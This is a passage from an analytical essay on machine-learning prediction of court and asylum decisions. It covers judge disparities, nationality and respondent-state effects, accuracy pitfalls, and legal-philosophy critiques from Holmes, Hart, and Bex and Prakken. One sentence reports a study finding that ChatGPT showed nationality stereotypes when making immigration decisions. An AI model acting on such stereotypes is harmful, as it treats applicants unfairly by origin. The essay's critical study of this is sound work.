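The study also counts the officers in each office whose grant rates differed from the office average by more than 50% of that average. In one office the average was 15%, so the count included any officer with a rate below 7.5% or above 22.5%, and 60% of officers were outside those limits. In another office the average for Ethiopians was 72%. A rate 50% above that would exceed 100%, so the count could include only officers who granted fewer than 36% of claims, and there were none. Part of the difference between the two offices arises because the measure sets narrower limits when the average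 is low.

Differences between courts are harder to interpret because the government sends cases to a court according to where the applicant lives. Chinese applicants won 7% of their cases in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues know of no reason why Orlando should attract so many more genuine refugees, but without random assignment they can't rule out that it does.

Random assignment also doesn't explain why two judges differ. In the study, grant rates varied with a judge's gender and previous work, such as experience in immigration enforcement. Those characteristics aren't random, so judges with different careers may differ in other ways too. A gap between two judges' grant rates doesn't show which judge is right, either. If one grants 20% of claims and another grants 60%, at least one of them must be getting many claims wrong, but the correct rate could be 20%, 60% or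 something else.

TRAC's *Asylum Disparities Persist, Regardless of Court Location and Nationality*, an analysis of immigration court records, also found large differences between judges in many cities. It concludes that the judge's identity is often more important than the facts of the case. Differences in grant rates alone can't establish this, because the comparison also requires measuring how much the facts matter. Later studies applied machine learning to the same courts. Barale and colleagues cite several that predicted asylum outcomes from the judge, the time of year and the place of the hearing, and *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) examines whether such extraneous factors influence decisions.

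A predictive model can help estimate a judge's effect on outcomes when courts assign cases at random. Researchers can train the model on the facts of each case and the judge's identity, then change only the judge and record how the predicted chance of success changes. Under random assignment, the average change estimates the judge's effect, and the model may also show which kinds of claim the judges treat most differently. If cases aren't randomly assigned, the change could instead reflect differences in the cases each judge receives.

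### Exposing inconsistency, and the risks

Courts can hardly correct an inconsistency they don't know about. Appeals expose individual errors, but a judge who rejects nearly every claim may write decisions that each look reasonable, so the pattern is visible only in the totals. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommend better training and more effective, independent review by higher bodies, but reject quotas for how many claims a judge should grant. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar, responded to their study with the article "Learning to Live with Unequal Justice" and warned against drastic remedies, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

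None of those uses requires a forecast for a particular case, but a litigant may want one to help steer a case towards a judge who is likely to favour it. Reliable predictions about judges would make this practice, known as judge-shopping, more rewarding. Random assignment prevents parties from choosing a judge within a court, but they may still be able to choose the court. For example, an asylum seeker who moves from Atlanta to Orlando can ask to transfer the case, although the court must find a good reason to allow it. In a court without random assignment, a party might time the filing to reach a certain judge, or withdraw a case and refile it.

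Knowing the judge can change the result of a case even when nobody can choose the judge. If the injured warehouse worker has a 70% chance of winning $400,000 before one judge and a 40% chance before another, the manufacturer's $200,000 offer is worth accepting only if the second judge hears the case.

Judge-shopping would also distort the evidence. If people with strong claims learned to avoid Judge Brown, his grant rate would fall further and he would look harsher than he is. Researchers could no longer use the difference between judges' grant rates to measure inconsistency, and a model trained on the new cases would make avoiding him seem even more sensible.

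The pressure on judges could be just as serious. A judge at the bottom of a public ranking can escape attention by moving towards the average, whether or not the average is right. The risk is greater for judges whose employer has an interest in the results. American immigration judges, for example, work for the Department of Justice, part of the same government whose lawyers oppose asylum claims in court.

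Rankings can also single out judges who have done nothing unusual. If every judge in a court has a true grant rate of 40% and decides 50 cases, about one judge in twenty will have an observed rate below 26% or above 54% by chance. A court that wants to find inconsistency without blaming judges for chance results could report the spread of grant rates among its judges, with the margin of error and how cases were assigned, and keep individual names for confidential review.

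## What models learn about nationality and the state being sued

A model can learn patterns from the applicant's nationality or from the respondent state, which is the country accused in a human rights case. If a Syrian complains to the Strasbourg court about conditions in a Greek detention centre, the applicant is Syrian and the respondent state is Greece. In one country's asylum cases, the same state decides every claim, so only the applicant's nationality varies. That nationality usually determines which country the applicant would have to return to.

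### When each one matters to the law

The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution on certain grounds, one of which is nationality. Nationality also determines which country's conditions the court has to examine, so grant rates should differ between nationalities. *Data analysis of decisions on asylum applications and recognition rates* (2026), a fact sheet from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), reports that 65% of appeal decisions for Syrians in 2025 granted protection, compared with 36% for Iranians, 10% for Turks and 3% for Colombians.

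But nationality has no bearing on whether an applicant filed on time or whether a medical report is genuine. Using it to predict the answers to such questions is a shortcut, and it can be a poor substitute for evidence. A model may predict that a Colombian journalist will lose because most Colombian applicants do, and give no weight to the death threats on which the claim depends.

Even where nationality is relevant, its effect varies by year and country. The success rate for Turks in Germany fell from 15% to 9% in a year, while in France it rose slightly to 17%. For Afghans, the rate across Europe fell from 33% to 27%. These changes could reflect conditions in Turkey and Afghanistan, the mix of people appealing or how courts assess claims. New EU asylum rules have applied since June 2026, so a model trained on the 2025 decisions may already be out of date.

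The European Convention on Human Rights sets the same standards for every state, so no state should lose a case because of which state it is. But a state's record can be relevant evidence. If the court has repeatedly found a country's prisons overcrowded and the government has done nothing about it, the next prisoner's complaint will probably succeed, and a model can infer something about prison conditions from the state's name. A model that used the same prison cases to predict the outcome of a complaint about a newspaper article would be relying on a shortcut, because those cases aren't relevant to the complaint.

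### Two courts with the same grant rates

Suppose two courts each hear 100 asylum claims from country A and 100 from country B. Each court grants 60 of the claims from A and 20 of those from B.

| | Valid claims from A | Granted | Valid claims from B | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First court | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Second court | 60 | 60 | 60 | 20 |

The first court grants every valid claim and rejects the rest, so its grant rates differ because the claims differ. The second court receives equally strong claims from both countries but disbelieves two-thirds of the people from country B who have valid claims.

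The data include nationalities and outcomes, but not whether each claim was valid. A model fitted to them will predict a grant for everyone from A and a refusal for everyone from B. It will be right in 140 of 200 cases, or 70%, compared with 60% for always predicting refusal. The model and its score are the same for both courts, so neither can show which court is discriminating. The score also doesn't show that judges ignore individual facts, because nationality predicts 70% of the first court's decisions even though that court decides entirely on the merits.

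Adding more facts helps only if someone other than the judge recorded them. Suppose the second court writes that the 40 people it wrongly refused were "not credible". A model with a field for credibility would attribute those refusals to credibility, and nationality would seem to play almost no part, even though the credibility findings would themselves be discriminatory.

Randomly assigning cases to judges can separate the effect of a judge from the mix of cases, but nobody can assign nationality at random. Random assignment can still show whether judges differ in how they treat nationalities. If two judges receive the same mix of claims, and one grants 60% of those from country A and 20% from country B while the other grants 40% from each, they differ in this way, but the rates don't show which judge is right.

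The difference in grant rates is a disparity, but it is discrimination only if decision-makers treat like claims differently because of nationality. Barale and colleagues similarly argue that a disparity is unfair only when no legally relevant factor can explain it. In their Canadian data, a model given only the claimant's citizenship, gender, sexual orientation and whether they were a minor was 73.0% accurate, almost the same as the 72.9% achieved by always predicting refusal.

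That result doesn't rule out discrimination. A yes-or-no forecast changes only when the estimated chance of success crosses 50%. If a court granted 40% of claims from one country and 5% from another, "refuse" would be the best forecast for both, and knowing the country would not improve accuracy.

### Two American asylum predictors

Two 2017 studies used US immigration court records, which include both nationality and the judge. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) used only information available when an applicant learns the hearing date and the judge's name. They trained random forests on 482,000 records and tested them on another 120,500, of which 35% were grants.

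| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always "deny") | 65% |
| Nationality and language | 70% |
| Judge | 71% |
| Judge and nationality | 76% |
| Judge, nationality and date of the notice | 78% |
| Everything available at the start | 82% |

The abstract states that the judge and nationality alone give 80% accuracy, but in the paper's results that combination reached 76%. Accuracy exceeded 80% only when the model used all the features, including the place of the hearing, the type of application and whether the applicant had a lawyer. The training and test cases were also not split by date.

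Adding nationality to the judge's identity raised accuracy by five percentage points. Grant rates varied much more by nationality: 53% for applicants from China, 35% for Colombia, 16% for Haiti, 11% for Guatemala and under 9% for El Salvador. Only China's rate is above 50%, so a forecast based on nationality alone would be "deny" for the other four. Predicting "grant" instead of "deny" for everyone from China would raise overall accuracy by only about one point. The rest of the gain must come from nationalities with fewer applicants or from differences in how individual judges treat each country.

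Dunn and colleagues worry that such early predictability means judges make snap decisions. They accept that a violent conflict might justify deciding a case on the country and date alone, but note that some judges are more predictable than others even though courts assign cases at random. They also found that the most predictable judges hold fewer hearings. These findings support their concern better than the accuracy figure does, because the fair court in the example above is predictable too. However, they acknowledge that a judge who grants almost nothing is bound to be predictable. Local procedure could also affect the number of hearings.

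The other study, *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?* (Chen and Eagel, 2017), had a stricter test. For each year, Chen and Eagel trained a random forest on all earlier years and predicted the next twelve months. The data covered 492,903 hearings before 441 judges. The model's 137 features included nationality, family size, the judge's past decisions, the news and the weather.

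The headline accuracy of 82% is for 2013. The listed correct and incorrect predictions give an accuracy of 78% over the whole period, compared with 75% for always predicting denial. The model correctly predicted three-quarters of the grants, but only 55% of its grant predictions were right, so an applicant could have little confidence in a favourable forecast.

Some features also contained information from the future. A judge's average grant rate, for example, excluded the case being predicted but included later ones. Chen and Eagel removed these features and report an average accuracy of 79%. That figure covers many years, whereas the 82% is for a single year, so the difference doesn't show that accuracy fell.

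After the change, nationality's importance score rose from 2.4% to 10%. It rose because the model had lost several strong features, not because judges had started paying more attention to nationality. The score measures how much a model relies on a feature given the others it has, so a low score for nationality in another study wouldn't show that it hardly affected the decisions.

Chen and Eagel trace about 40% of the errors to one nationality at one court in the early 2000s. They identify the country as Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and the court as probably New York, and suggest the Second Congo War may explain the errors. A sudden change in a country's conditions would mislead a model trained on earlier years. But 40% of all errors would be about 43,000 hearings, and in the similar data used by Dunn and colleagues, only China has that many records. Either the 40% refers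 only to errors from those years or the nationality code belongs to another country.

### Danish appeals

Such results depend heavily on the method, as a Danish study shows. For *Machine Learning and Asylum Adjudications* (2022), Katsikouli, Byrne and colleagues collected about 8,000 summaries of decisions by Denmark's Refugee Appeals Board from 2003 to 2020. The immigration service had already rejected all the applicants, so the data leave out everyone whose claim succeeded the first time.

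About half of the Eritreans won their appeals. Nobody from Morocco or Libya did, and neither did anyone who had not disclosed a country of origin. Katsikouli and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because nationality, religion and gender can all affect someone's risk of persecution, which is the legal question. They say factors such as the judge's identity, however, should be irrelevant.

They extracted 13 features from the summaries, including nationality, ethnicity, religion and the year the applicant entered Denmark, and tested every combination of them with six types of classifier. On a balanced set of cases, where guessing would be right half the time, the best random forest was 82% accurate, the best decision tree 78% and the best neural network 69%. Naive Bayes and support vector machines never exceeded 62%. A researcher who tried only one type of classifier could have concluded that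 these decisions were highly predictable or barely predictable, depending on the type.

Part of this gap probably arises because the researchers coded each country, religion and ethnic group as a number. A decision tree can separate country 40 from the rest with a few cutoffs, but a linear classifier has to give country 40 twice the effect of country 20. It could therefore miss a strong nationality pattern that the trees found easily.

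The 82% is also the best result from roughly 8,000 combinations of features, and picking the best of so many favours combinations that scored well by chance. On the full, unbalanced data, classifiers that mostly picked one outcome scored about 78%, so a random forest's 85% on the same data is a modest improvement. The features came from the board's own summaries and included whether the summary noted discrepancies in the applicant's case, so the models were categorising outcomes, not forecasting them.

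Researchers can now use language models to extract such facts. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) used one to categorise 32,462 Canadian refugee decisions, including by whether the person had claimed protection in time. The paper doesn't predict outcomes, but facts like these could help separate a nationality's typical claims from how judges treat those claims. The extraction isn't fully reliable, though. When the model categorised 585 decisions a second time with identical settings, its answer on timing matched the first in 94% of them.

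A general language model may also have associations with nationalities that don't come from any court's decisions. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) had ChatGPT make immigration decisions and found that it showed stereotypes and biases about nationality, despite its safeguards against discrimination. The study didn't test forecasting, so it doesn't show how much these biases would affect a prediction of what a judge will do. They would still be a problem in a forecast, which should reflect the court's record rather than stereotypes from elsewhere.

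### Uneven scores across Europe

At the Strasbourg court, a model can predict judgments much better for some respondent states than for others. For *FairLex*, a set of tests for fairness in legal prediction, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 9,000 judgments from 2001 to 2016 to predict which articles of the Convention, if any, a state had violated. On 1,000 later cases, its macro-F1 was 70.2 for cases against Central and Eastern European states and 48.7 for cases against the rest.

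The first group supplied 80% of the training cases, which is an obvious explanation for the gap but probably not the only one. Chalkidis and colleagues examined ten attributes, such as age and region, and the group with the fewest cases had the worst score for only four of them. The mix of outcomes also changed more between training and test cases for the second group of states, and 57% of its test cases belonged to the category the model predicted worst, compared with 7% for the first group.

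These differences make the two scores hard to compare, because an article with only a few violations in one group can greatly lower that group's macro-F1. The gap shows that the model is less useful for cases against Western European states, but not that the model or the court favours either group.

Chalkidis and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce the gap. One, adversarial removal, trains the model to predict outcomes while making it hard to tell which group a state belongs to. Another, group DRO, gives more weight during training to whichever group the model is doing worse on. Even the standard model's results in these experiments differ from the 70.2 and 48.7 above, so the results are best compared with each other.

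| Training method | Average macro-F1 | Weaker group | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.2 | 44.9 | 16.6 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 54.4 | 48.9 | 11.0 |
| Adversarial removal | 53.8 | 47.9 | 11.6 |
| Group DRO | 55.0 | 49.8 | 10.4 |

(The gap is twice the standard deviation given in the paper, since there are only two groups.)

Drawing equal numbers of cases from each group (the second row) did slightly better than adversarial removal, which used the same sampling but also hid the group from the model. Hiding the group therefore appears to have added nothing to the gain from equal sampling. None of the methods worked consistently across the other attributes and courts.

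### Training a model to lose the state

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, tried to remove the identity of each respondent state instead of just its region. In their model, an encoder *F* turns the facts of a case, *x*, into a list of numbers. A classifier *C* uses that list to predict the outcome, *y*, and a discriminator *D* uses it to guess the respondent state, *s*.

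The discriminator learns to guess the state as well as it can, by minimising its error L(D(F(x)), s). The encoder and the classifier learn to minimise

L(C(F(x)), y) − λ L(D(F(x)), s)

The first term is the error in predicting the outcome. The second is the discriminator's error, which is subtracted, so the encoder can lower the total by making it larger. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. If λ is 0.1, the outcome error is 0.50 and the discriminator's error is 1.0, the total is 0.40. If the encoder changes its list so that the outcome error rises to 0.55 but the discriminator's error rises to 2.0, the total falls to 0.35. Training therefore favors the second list, even though it predicts outcomes slightly less well.

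All three parts train together. The discriminator passes back the adjustments that would help it predict the state, and a step called gradient reversal flips their sign before they reach the encoder.

Santosh and colleagues compared this model with an otherwise identical one without a discriminator. They also asked a Strasbourg specialist to mark the legally important paragraphs in some of the cases, and used another team's annotations for the rest. If the expert had marked five paragraphs, they took the five that influenced the model most and counted how many the expert had also marked.

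| Task | Macro-F1, state kept | Macro-F1, state removed | Expert overlap, state kept | Expert overlap, state removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation? | 82.7 | 81.2 | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| Which articles did the applicant invoke? | 66.9 | 66.6 | 41.5% | 42.4% |
| Which articles did the state violate? | 58.4 | 56.4 | 41.9% | 43.6% |
| Which of the invoked articles did it violate? | 67.3 | 66.9 | 41.9% | 43.2% |

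Removing the state lowered performance by between 0.3 and 2.0 points. The models' overlap with the experts rose on every task, but by less than two points, with a standard error of about three. Picking paragraphs at random would have given an overlap of 28% on the first task and 37% on the others, so both models relied mostly on paragraphs the experts had not marked.

The small loss in performance has two possible explanations. The state may not have been very useful for prediction once the model had the facts. Or the encoder may have kept the information in a form that this discriminator could not detect but another could. One could check whether the information remains by freezing the trained encoder and training a new classifier to predict the state from its output, but Santosh and colleagues do not report such a test.

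They also found that words about nationality could predict the outcome for a reason unrelated to any country. Nearly three-quarters of the "no violation" cases in one training set were applications that the court had declared inadmissible. The facts in those decisions almost always opened with a sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In judgments on the other cases, that sentence was in a section the dataset left out. The words "national" and "represented" were therefore associated with "no violation", and adding "represented" to the facts of a violation case could reverse the model's prediction. Paragraph numbers, which also differed between the two kinds of document, had an even larger effect. Removing them from the test cases cut the original model's macro-F1 from 81 to 51.

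### Why deleting the field is not enough

Deleting the nationality field from the data may not stop a model from using nationality, because other fields often contain the same information. An applicant who speaks Tigrinya and reached Europe through Sudan and Libya is probably from Eritrea. The model can give the language and the route the weight it would have given to nationality, without first inferring the country. If everyone from country B in the earlier example spoke a language that nobody from country A spoke, the model would make the same 200 predictions without the nationality field.

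Deleting words from a text may not remove the information they carry. When Santosh and colleagues removed the words that best predicted which articles an applicant had invoked, a simple model's accuracy on that task hardly fell, because it could use other words on the same topics. Similarly, place names can reveal the respondent state even after its name is deleted.

Adversarial training can remove clues to the state's identity that nobody thought to list, but it can't tell those clues apart from evidence. If 80 of 100 complaints about overcrowded cells are against one state, a description of ten prisoners sharing a tiny cell helps the discriminator guess the state, so the training rewards the encoder for discarding it. Yet those conditions are what the applicant has to prove. Santosh and colleagues mention prison overcrowding as a pattern specific to certain states. The same would happen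 in asylum cases if a model had to discard references to forced conscription because they mostly appear in claims from one country.

Adjusting λ changes how much information the model loses, but someone who knows the law has to decide which information it should lose, and lawyers may disagree. The specialist in the Strasbourg study classed "religious" as irrelevant, reasoning that the word alone doesn't indicate what a legal rule requires. Another lawyer might keep it in a case about freedom of religion.

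Whether to remove nationality from the data depends on what the model is for. An applicant who wants to know what a court will probably do needs a forecast that takes nationality into account, even if the court's use of it is unfair. A tool that uses nationality to help an official decide which claims to examine first could pass that unfairness on to new applicants. Anyone checking a court or a tool for discrimination needs records of nationality to compare how people from different countries fare.

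## Why a correct prediction is not a legal reason

A forecast based on nationality and the judge's past decisions can be useful to an asylum applicant, but the judge can't use it as a reason for the decision. If a judge refused a Colombian's claim because she refuses most Colombians, her judgment would give no legal ground for the refusal, even if the forecast was correct.

### Holmes's prophecies and Hart's scorer

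In his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*, Holmes says people pay lawyers because they want to know when the courts will use the power of the state against them. To see the law clearly, he suggests looking at it as a "bad man" would, someone with no moral scruples who wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. This man cares what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do, not which principles the law follows from. Holmes accordingly defines the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, a duty to keep a contract is just a prediction that anyone who breaks it will have to pay damages.

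Holmes applies the same test to facts. A lawyer leaves out that the client wore a white hat when making a contract, because the court will act the same way whatever the client had on. But if clients in white hats did lose more often, for whatever reason, a forecaster would have to take the hat into account, even though a judge still couldn't do so when deciding the case.

Holmes was describing the law for people who advise clients, and he didn't think judges should decide by forecasting. In the same lecture he says judges have a duty to weigh "considerations of social advantage". He also expected the future of legal study to belong to "the man of statistics and the master of economics", but there he was objecting to rules that survive only because courts laid them down centuries ago. A tool that reproduces past decisions would be poorly suited to correcting that problem.

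The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) argues in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, that the prediction theory can at best describe what private people and their advisers say about the law, not what a court says. A judge who writes that a manufacturer owed a worker a duty of care isn't guessing how the case will end. Hart writes that a judge's statement that a rule is valid is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision" (quoted in Finnis, 2007, *On Hart's Ways*).

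Hart compares the judge to the official scorer in a game. Without a scorer, the players keep count themselves by applying the scoring rule. Once there is a scorer, the scorer's rulings are final, but a player who keeps count is still applying the rule, not predicting what the scorer will announce. The scorer is applying it too and can make a mistake, such as recording a run when the batsman never moved, even though the ruling stands. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". The scorer could not make a mistake in that game, and the players could only predict the scorer's rulings.

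Finnis describes a related argument from a 1958 article by Hart and Stuart Hampshire, who held that people know what they are going to do from their reasons for doing it, not from evidence about their past behaviour. Finnis accepts much of this but objects that Hart and Hampshire confuse such knowledge with certainty about what will happen. A judge who has refused 90 of the last 100 claims could predict a refusal in the next one, as could anyone else with the figures, but the judge would still have to decide the claim.

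### Forecasts without reasons

Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, think machine-learning predictors treat judges in the way Hart said one shouldn't. They call the approach a "jurisprudence of behaviorism", after the school of psychology associated with B. F. Skinner, because it treats a judge as a box that turns inputs into outputs. They compare it to forecasting a storm from records of 10,000 earlier storms without understanding the atmosphere. The forecast may be excellent, but a judge, unlike a storm, can be persuaded.

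Pasquale and Cashwell mainly criticise the Strasbourg experiment by Aletras and colleagues. One of its most predictive groups of words for private-life cases included "son", "body", "result" and "russian". Pasquale and Cashwell worry that a court using such a model to decide which applications to hear first might favour sons over daughters or Russians over Poles. The group also contained "burial", "attack" and "died", so it may have picked out complaints by the families of people killed in attacks. A lawyer could turn that into a legal category and ask whether a new case belongs in it, but the classifier only adds up the weights.

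They also imagine researchers who record the judges' breakfasts and the size of their shirt buttons, and eventually find some combination that is right 79% of the time. This is a weak criticism of the experiment, because a chance pattern in the training cases will usually fail on cases held back for testing. But if button size really did predict decisions year after year, a judge would still be wrong to rely on it, however strong the statistics, even though a litigant would be foolish to ignore it.

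A judge's published reasons give the losing party something to attack on appeal, even if they aren't an accurate history of what the judge was thinking. Defenders of opaque software sometimes object that judges are opaque too. Pasquale and Cashwell quote a Wisconsin assistant attorney general who said of a judge's head that "it's a black box, too". Judges may decide by instinct and find the reasons afterwards, but Hart answers that an instinctive decision can still follow rules. A chess player who moves without thinking can still be following the rules of chess, provided that the player would justify the move by them and accept criticism for breaking them.

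The best reply to Pasquale and Cashwell is that most people who need a forecast aren't judges. The injured warehouse worker with a $200,000 settlement offer needs to know the chance of winning and doesn't have to justify anything to the manufacturer, so a forecast from button sizes would do if it were reliable. Hart himself gives predictions "an important place in the law". Where a rule is unclear, he thinks a lawyer can often offer no more than "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do". Where the rule is clear, predictions usually work because judges follow it, just as we can predict that a chess player will move a bishop diagonally.

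Pasquale and Cashwell also object to private use because richer litigants can buy better tools and lawyers may turn away good claims that biased courts tend to reject. These objections concern who gets the forecasts and what people do with them, and they would also apply to an experienced lawyer's forecasts.

### Whether an 80% forecast should change a judge's mind

Suppose the forklift case has reached trial and the judge is inclined to find for the worker, but a tool that has been right 80% of the time forecasts a win for the manufacturer. In *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, Bex and Prakken (2021) reject, in two steps, the argument that there must therefore be an 80% chance that a typical judge would find for the manufacturer, and that a decision most colleagues would reach is probably the right one.

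The 80% accuracy was measured on a test set. It applies to future cases only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the tool made its test predictions for the right reasons. The first two conditions can fail because of drift, and the third can fail if the tool relied on shortcuts.

Even if all three hold, the 80% describes a group of cases. Applying it to one case assumes that nothing else known about that case matters. Bex and Prakken compare this to drawing a ball from an urn with 80 red balls and 20 blue ones. If that is all someone knows, 80% is a sensible estimate for red. But if they also know that the blue balls were added last and never mixed in, a ball from the top is probably blue. The judge in the forklift case has heard the witnesses and read the maintenance records, and so also knows far more than the overall frequency. Every case belongs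 to many groups, each with its own frequency, and philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the reference class problem. The judge should use the group that reflects everything the judge knows.

Bex and Prakken consider a mix of clear and hard cases. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases are clear and the tool predicts them all correctly, while the other 400 are hard and it predicts half of them correctly. It is right in 800 cases, or 80%, but in a hard case its forecast is no more reliable than a coin toss. The judge has to study a case to find out whether it is clear or hard, and by then has done the work that the forecast was supposed to help with.

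Many tools give a separate probability for each case, but Bex and Prakken argue that this does not solve the problem, because a tool can be very confident and wrong. A calibration test can partly address this concern. Even so, a well-calibrated 90% is a frequency among cases the model treats as similar, and the judge may know something that distinguishes this case from the others.

Bex and Prakken reject a comparison with medicine, where a doctor might be expected to consult an algorithm that detects skin cancer better than people do. The doctor and the algorithm are both trying to detect cancer, and examining the cells under a microscope shows which of them was right. A legal prediction system estimates what a judge will decide, while the judge has to work out what the decision should be.

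### When the judge and the tool disagree

Suppose experts could establish the legally correct result in 1,000 cases, and the tool's forecasts matched it in 800. This is a generous assumption, because real accuracy figures measure agreement with courts, which make mistakes. Suppose also that a judge disagrees with the tool in 200 of these cases. If each case has only two possible outcomes, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. The table shows three possible judges.

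| Judge correct in all cases | Tool correct in all cases | Judge right when they disagree | Tool right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 800 | 150 | 50 |
| 800 | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| 700 | 800 | 50 | 150 |

The tool is 80% accurate in every row, but when it and the judge disagree, it is right anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of the time. To know which figure applies, the judge would also have to know their own accuracy, and someone would have to review the judge's decisions independently to measure it.

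Even a tool that is more accurate than a judge overall may be less accurate in the kind of case being decided. Suppose that, for the judge in the last row, 140 of the 200 disagreements with the tool concern routine paperwork, and the tool is right in 130 of them. The other 60 depend on whether a witness is telling the truth, and the tool is right in 20 of them. The tool is then right in 150 of the 200 disagreements, but the judge is right in 40 of the 60 that depend on a witness. A judge who deferred to the tool because of its overall accuracy would make more mistakes in those cases.

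Bex and Prakken conclude that judges shouldn't use a predictor that can't give legal reasons for its forecasts, but their argument may not support a conclusion that strong. An unexpected forecast in a case that looked clear could prompt a judge to recheck the file and find a precedent that both sides had missed. That would be useful, but the judge would change the decision because of the precedent and would cite it in the judgment. Bex and Prakken fear that in practice judges would feel pressure to accept the forecast and think less hard about the case.

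### If every judge followed the tool

Some supporters hope that predictors will make courts more consistent. The surest way to get different judges to decide the same case alike would be to require them all to follow the same tool. Bex and Prakken point out that the tool's accuracy would then rise to 100%, because its forecasts would be causing the decisions.

Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases on their own, each with two possible outcomes, and get 850 legally right. The tool's forecasts match the judges' decisions in 800 cases, but only 750 of the forecasts are legally right.

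| | Judges decide for themselves | Judges follow the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that match the decision | 800 | 1,000 |
| Legally correct decisions | 850 | 750 |

When judges follow the tool, its accuracy rises by 20 percentage points to 100%, while the share of legally correct decisions falls by ten points. If 900 of the forecasts had been legally right, following the tool would have improved the decisions, and its accuracy would still have been 100%. Accuracy therefore no longer measures the quality of the decisions. Retraining the tool on the new decisions wouldn't help, because it would be learning from its own output. Bex and Prakken add that people would tend to treat the predicted decision as the legally correct one. In Hart's terms, the judges would be playing "scorer's discretion" with the tool as scorer.

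The tool also wouldn't necessarily treat like cases alike. A text classifier can miss a small difference in wording that matters in law, or treat two cases differently because of something legally irrelevant.

In their second paper of that year, Bex and Prakken consider a harder case for their view, in which research shows that judges who always follow a tool make fewer mistakes than judges who study each case. They compare such a court to a bank that lends by category of customer. The bank minimises its losses, even though it sometimes refuses a reliable borrower whose circumstances it never examined. If the only goal of a legal system were a low error rate, Bex and Prakken see no objection in principle to courts doing the same. But judges would have to ignore the details of each case, which current procedure almost certainly forbids. If judges used the forecast as one consideration among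 others, the improvement might disappear.

### What a model's explanation explains

Bex and Prakken think that if a predictor can help a judge, it is through its explanation rather than its forecast. But some explanations are no help. Galli and Sartor (2023), in *AI Approaches to Predictive Justice*, imagine a system that predicts that an appeal court will overturn a ruling because the court usually does so in commercial cases heard on a Monday with Judge Doe presiding. This explanation might accurately describe how the system works and be useful to a litigant, but Judge Doe couldn't give it as a reason in a judgment.

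Feature weights show how the model calculates its score, but different weights can produce the same forecasts. Suppose that in the training cases a missing maintenance log and a failed safety inspection always occur together, and that the pair adds 1.0 to the worker's score. One model could assign all 1.0 to the log, another could assign it to the inspection, and a third could give each 0.5. All three would make identical forecasts for those cases, though their weights seem to point to different reasons. None of the weights show whether the judges cared about the log, the inspection or something else that happened in the same cases.

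Highlighted passages are the parts of a text that most influenced the forecast, according to the method used to find them. In the Strasbourg experiment by Santosh and colleagues, the standard model was usually right about whether there had been a violation. But legal experts had marked only 31.5% of its most influential paragraphs as important, compared with 28% of paragraphs selected at random.

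Part of the mismatch may come from the method for measuring influence, or from experts overlooking relevant paragraphs. The experts also marked what ought to matter in law, which may differ from what persuaded the judges. A closer match would have been evidence that the model used legally relevant material, but not that it reproduced the court's reasoning.

Language models can write out full reasons for their predictions. In *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, for example, Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024) want models to predict and explain Indian judgments from the facts available when a case comes before the judges. A written rationale looks much more like a judgment than a table of weights does, but it is more generated text, not a record of how the model reached its answer. A model can take the outcome from a ruling in its training data and still write a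 plausible argument from precedent. A correct forecast can also come with the wrong reasons, as the three legal platforms' forecasts in *Chatrie* did.

Older systems start from legal reasons instead of adding them afterwards. Galli and Sartor describe HYPO, which handled trade secret disputes. Experts coded each precedent by its outcome and the factors that favoured each side. For example, it helped the defendant if the owner had revealed the secret during negotiations, or if anyone could have worked it out by taking the product apart. HYPO then compared a new case with precedents that shared its factors. Bex and Prakken report accuracies of up to 88% and 92% for later systems of this type. A lawyer can follow and dispute the arguments these systems produce, but experts have to code every case by hand, and their own views can influence the coding.

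Galli and Sartor are more hopeful than Bex and Prakken about what judges could do with a forecast that comes with an explanation. They suggest that a judge could treat the forecast as a summary of colleagues' experience, compare its factors with the case at hand, and then follow or depart from it with reasons. They also suggest that a court could use the predicted probability to identify contentious cases and assign more resources to them. Courts would need to do this carefully, because a probability near 50% may mean only that the model lacks useful information.

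Bex and Prakken think judges should treat an explanation like a law journal article and accept it only if its argument is good, however accurate the forecast is. Testing the quality of these explanations requires lawyers to rate the arguments, as doctors once rated the advice of the medical program MYCIN. Finding out whether the explanations help judges requires a separate test, which compares the decisions of judges who have the tool with those of judges who don't. Dutch researchers carried out studies of this kind with benefits officials in the 1980s and 1990s, but Bex and Prakken found few recent ones.

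### Markou on anticipation and judgment

Christopher Markou, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, thinks that forecasting threatens adjudication even if judges never see the forecasts. In a forthcoming article, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Markou on Judged in Advance* (2026), he draws on Hart and two other legal philosophers, Lon Fuller and Ronald Dworkin, to argue that law depends on people acting first and a court then judging what they did and settling what the law means by giving public reasons. Once lawyers use forecasts to choose cases, plan strategy and negotiate settlements, the forecasts take effect before any judgment. Managing expectations then replaces giving public reasons, and people lose some of the freedom to act first and be judged later.

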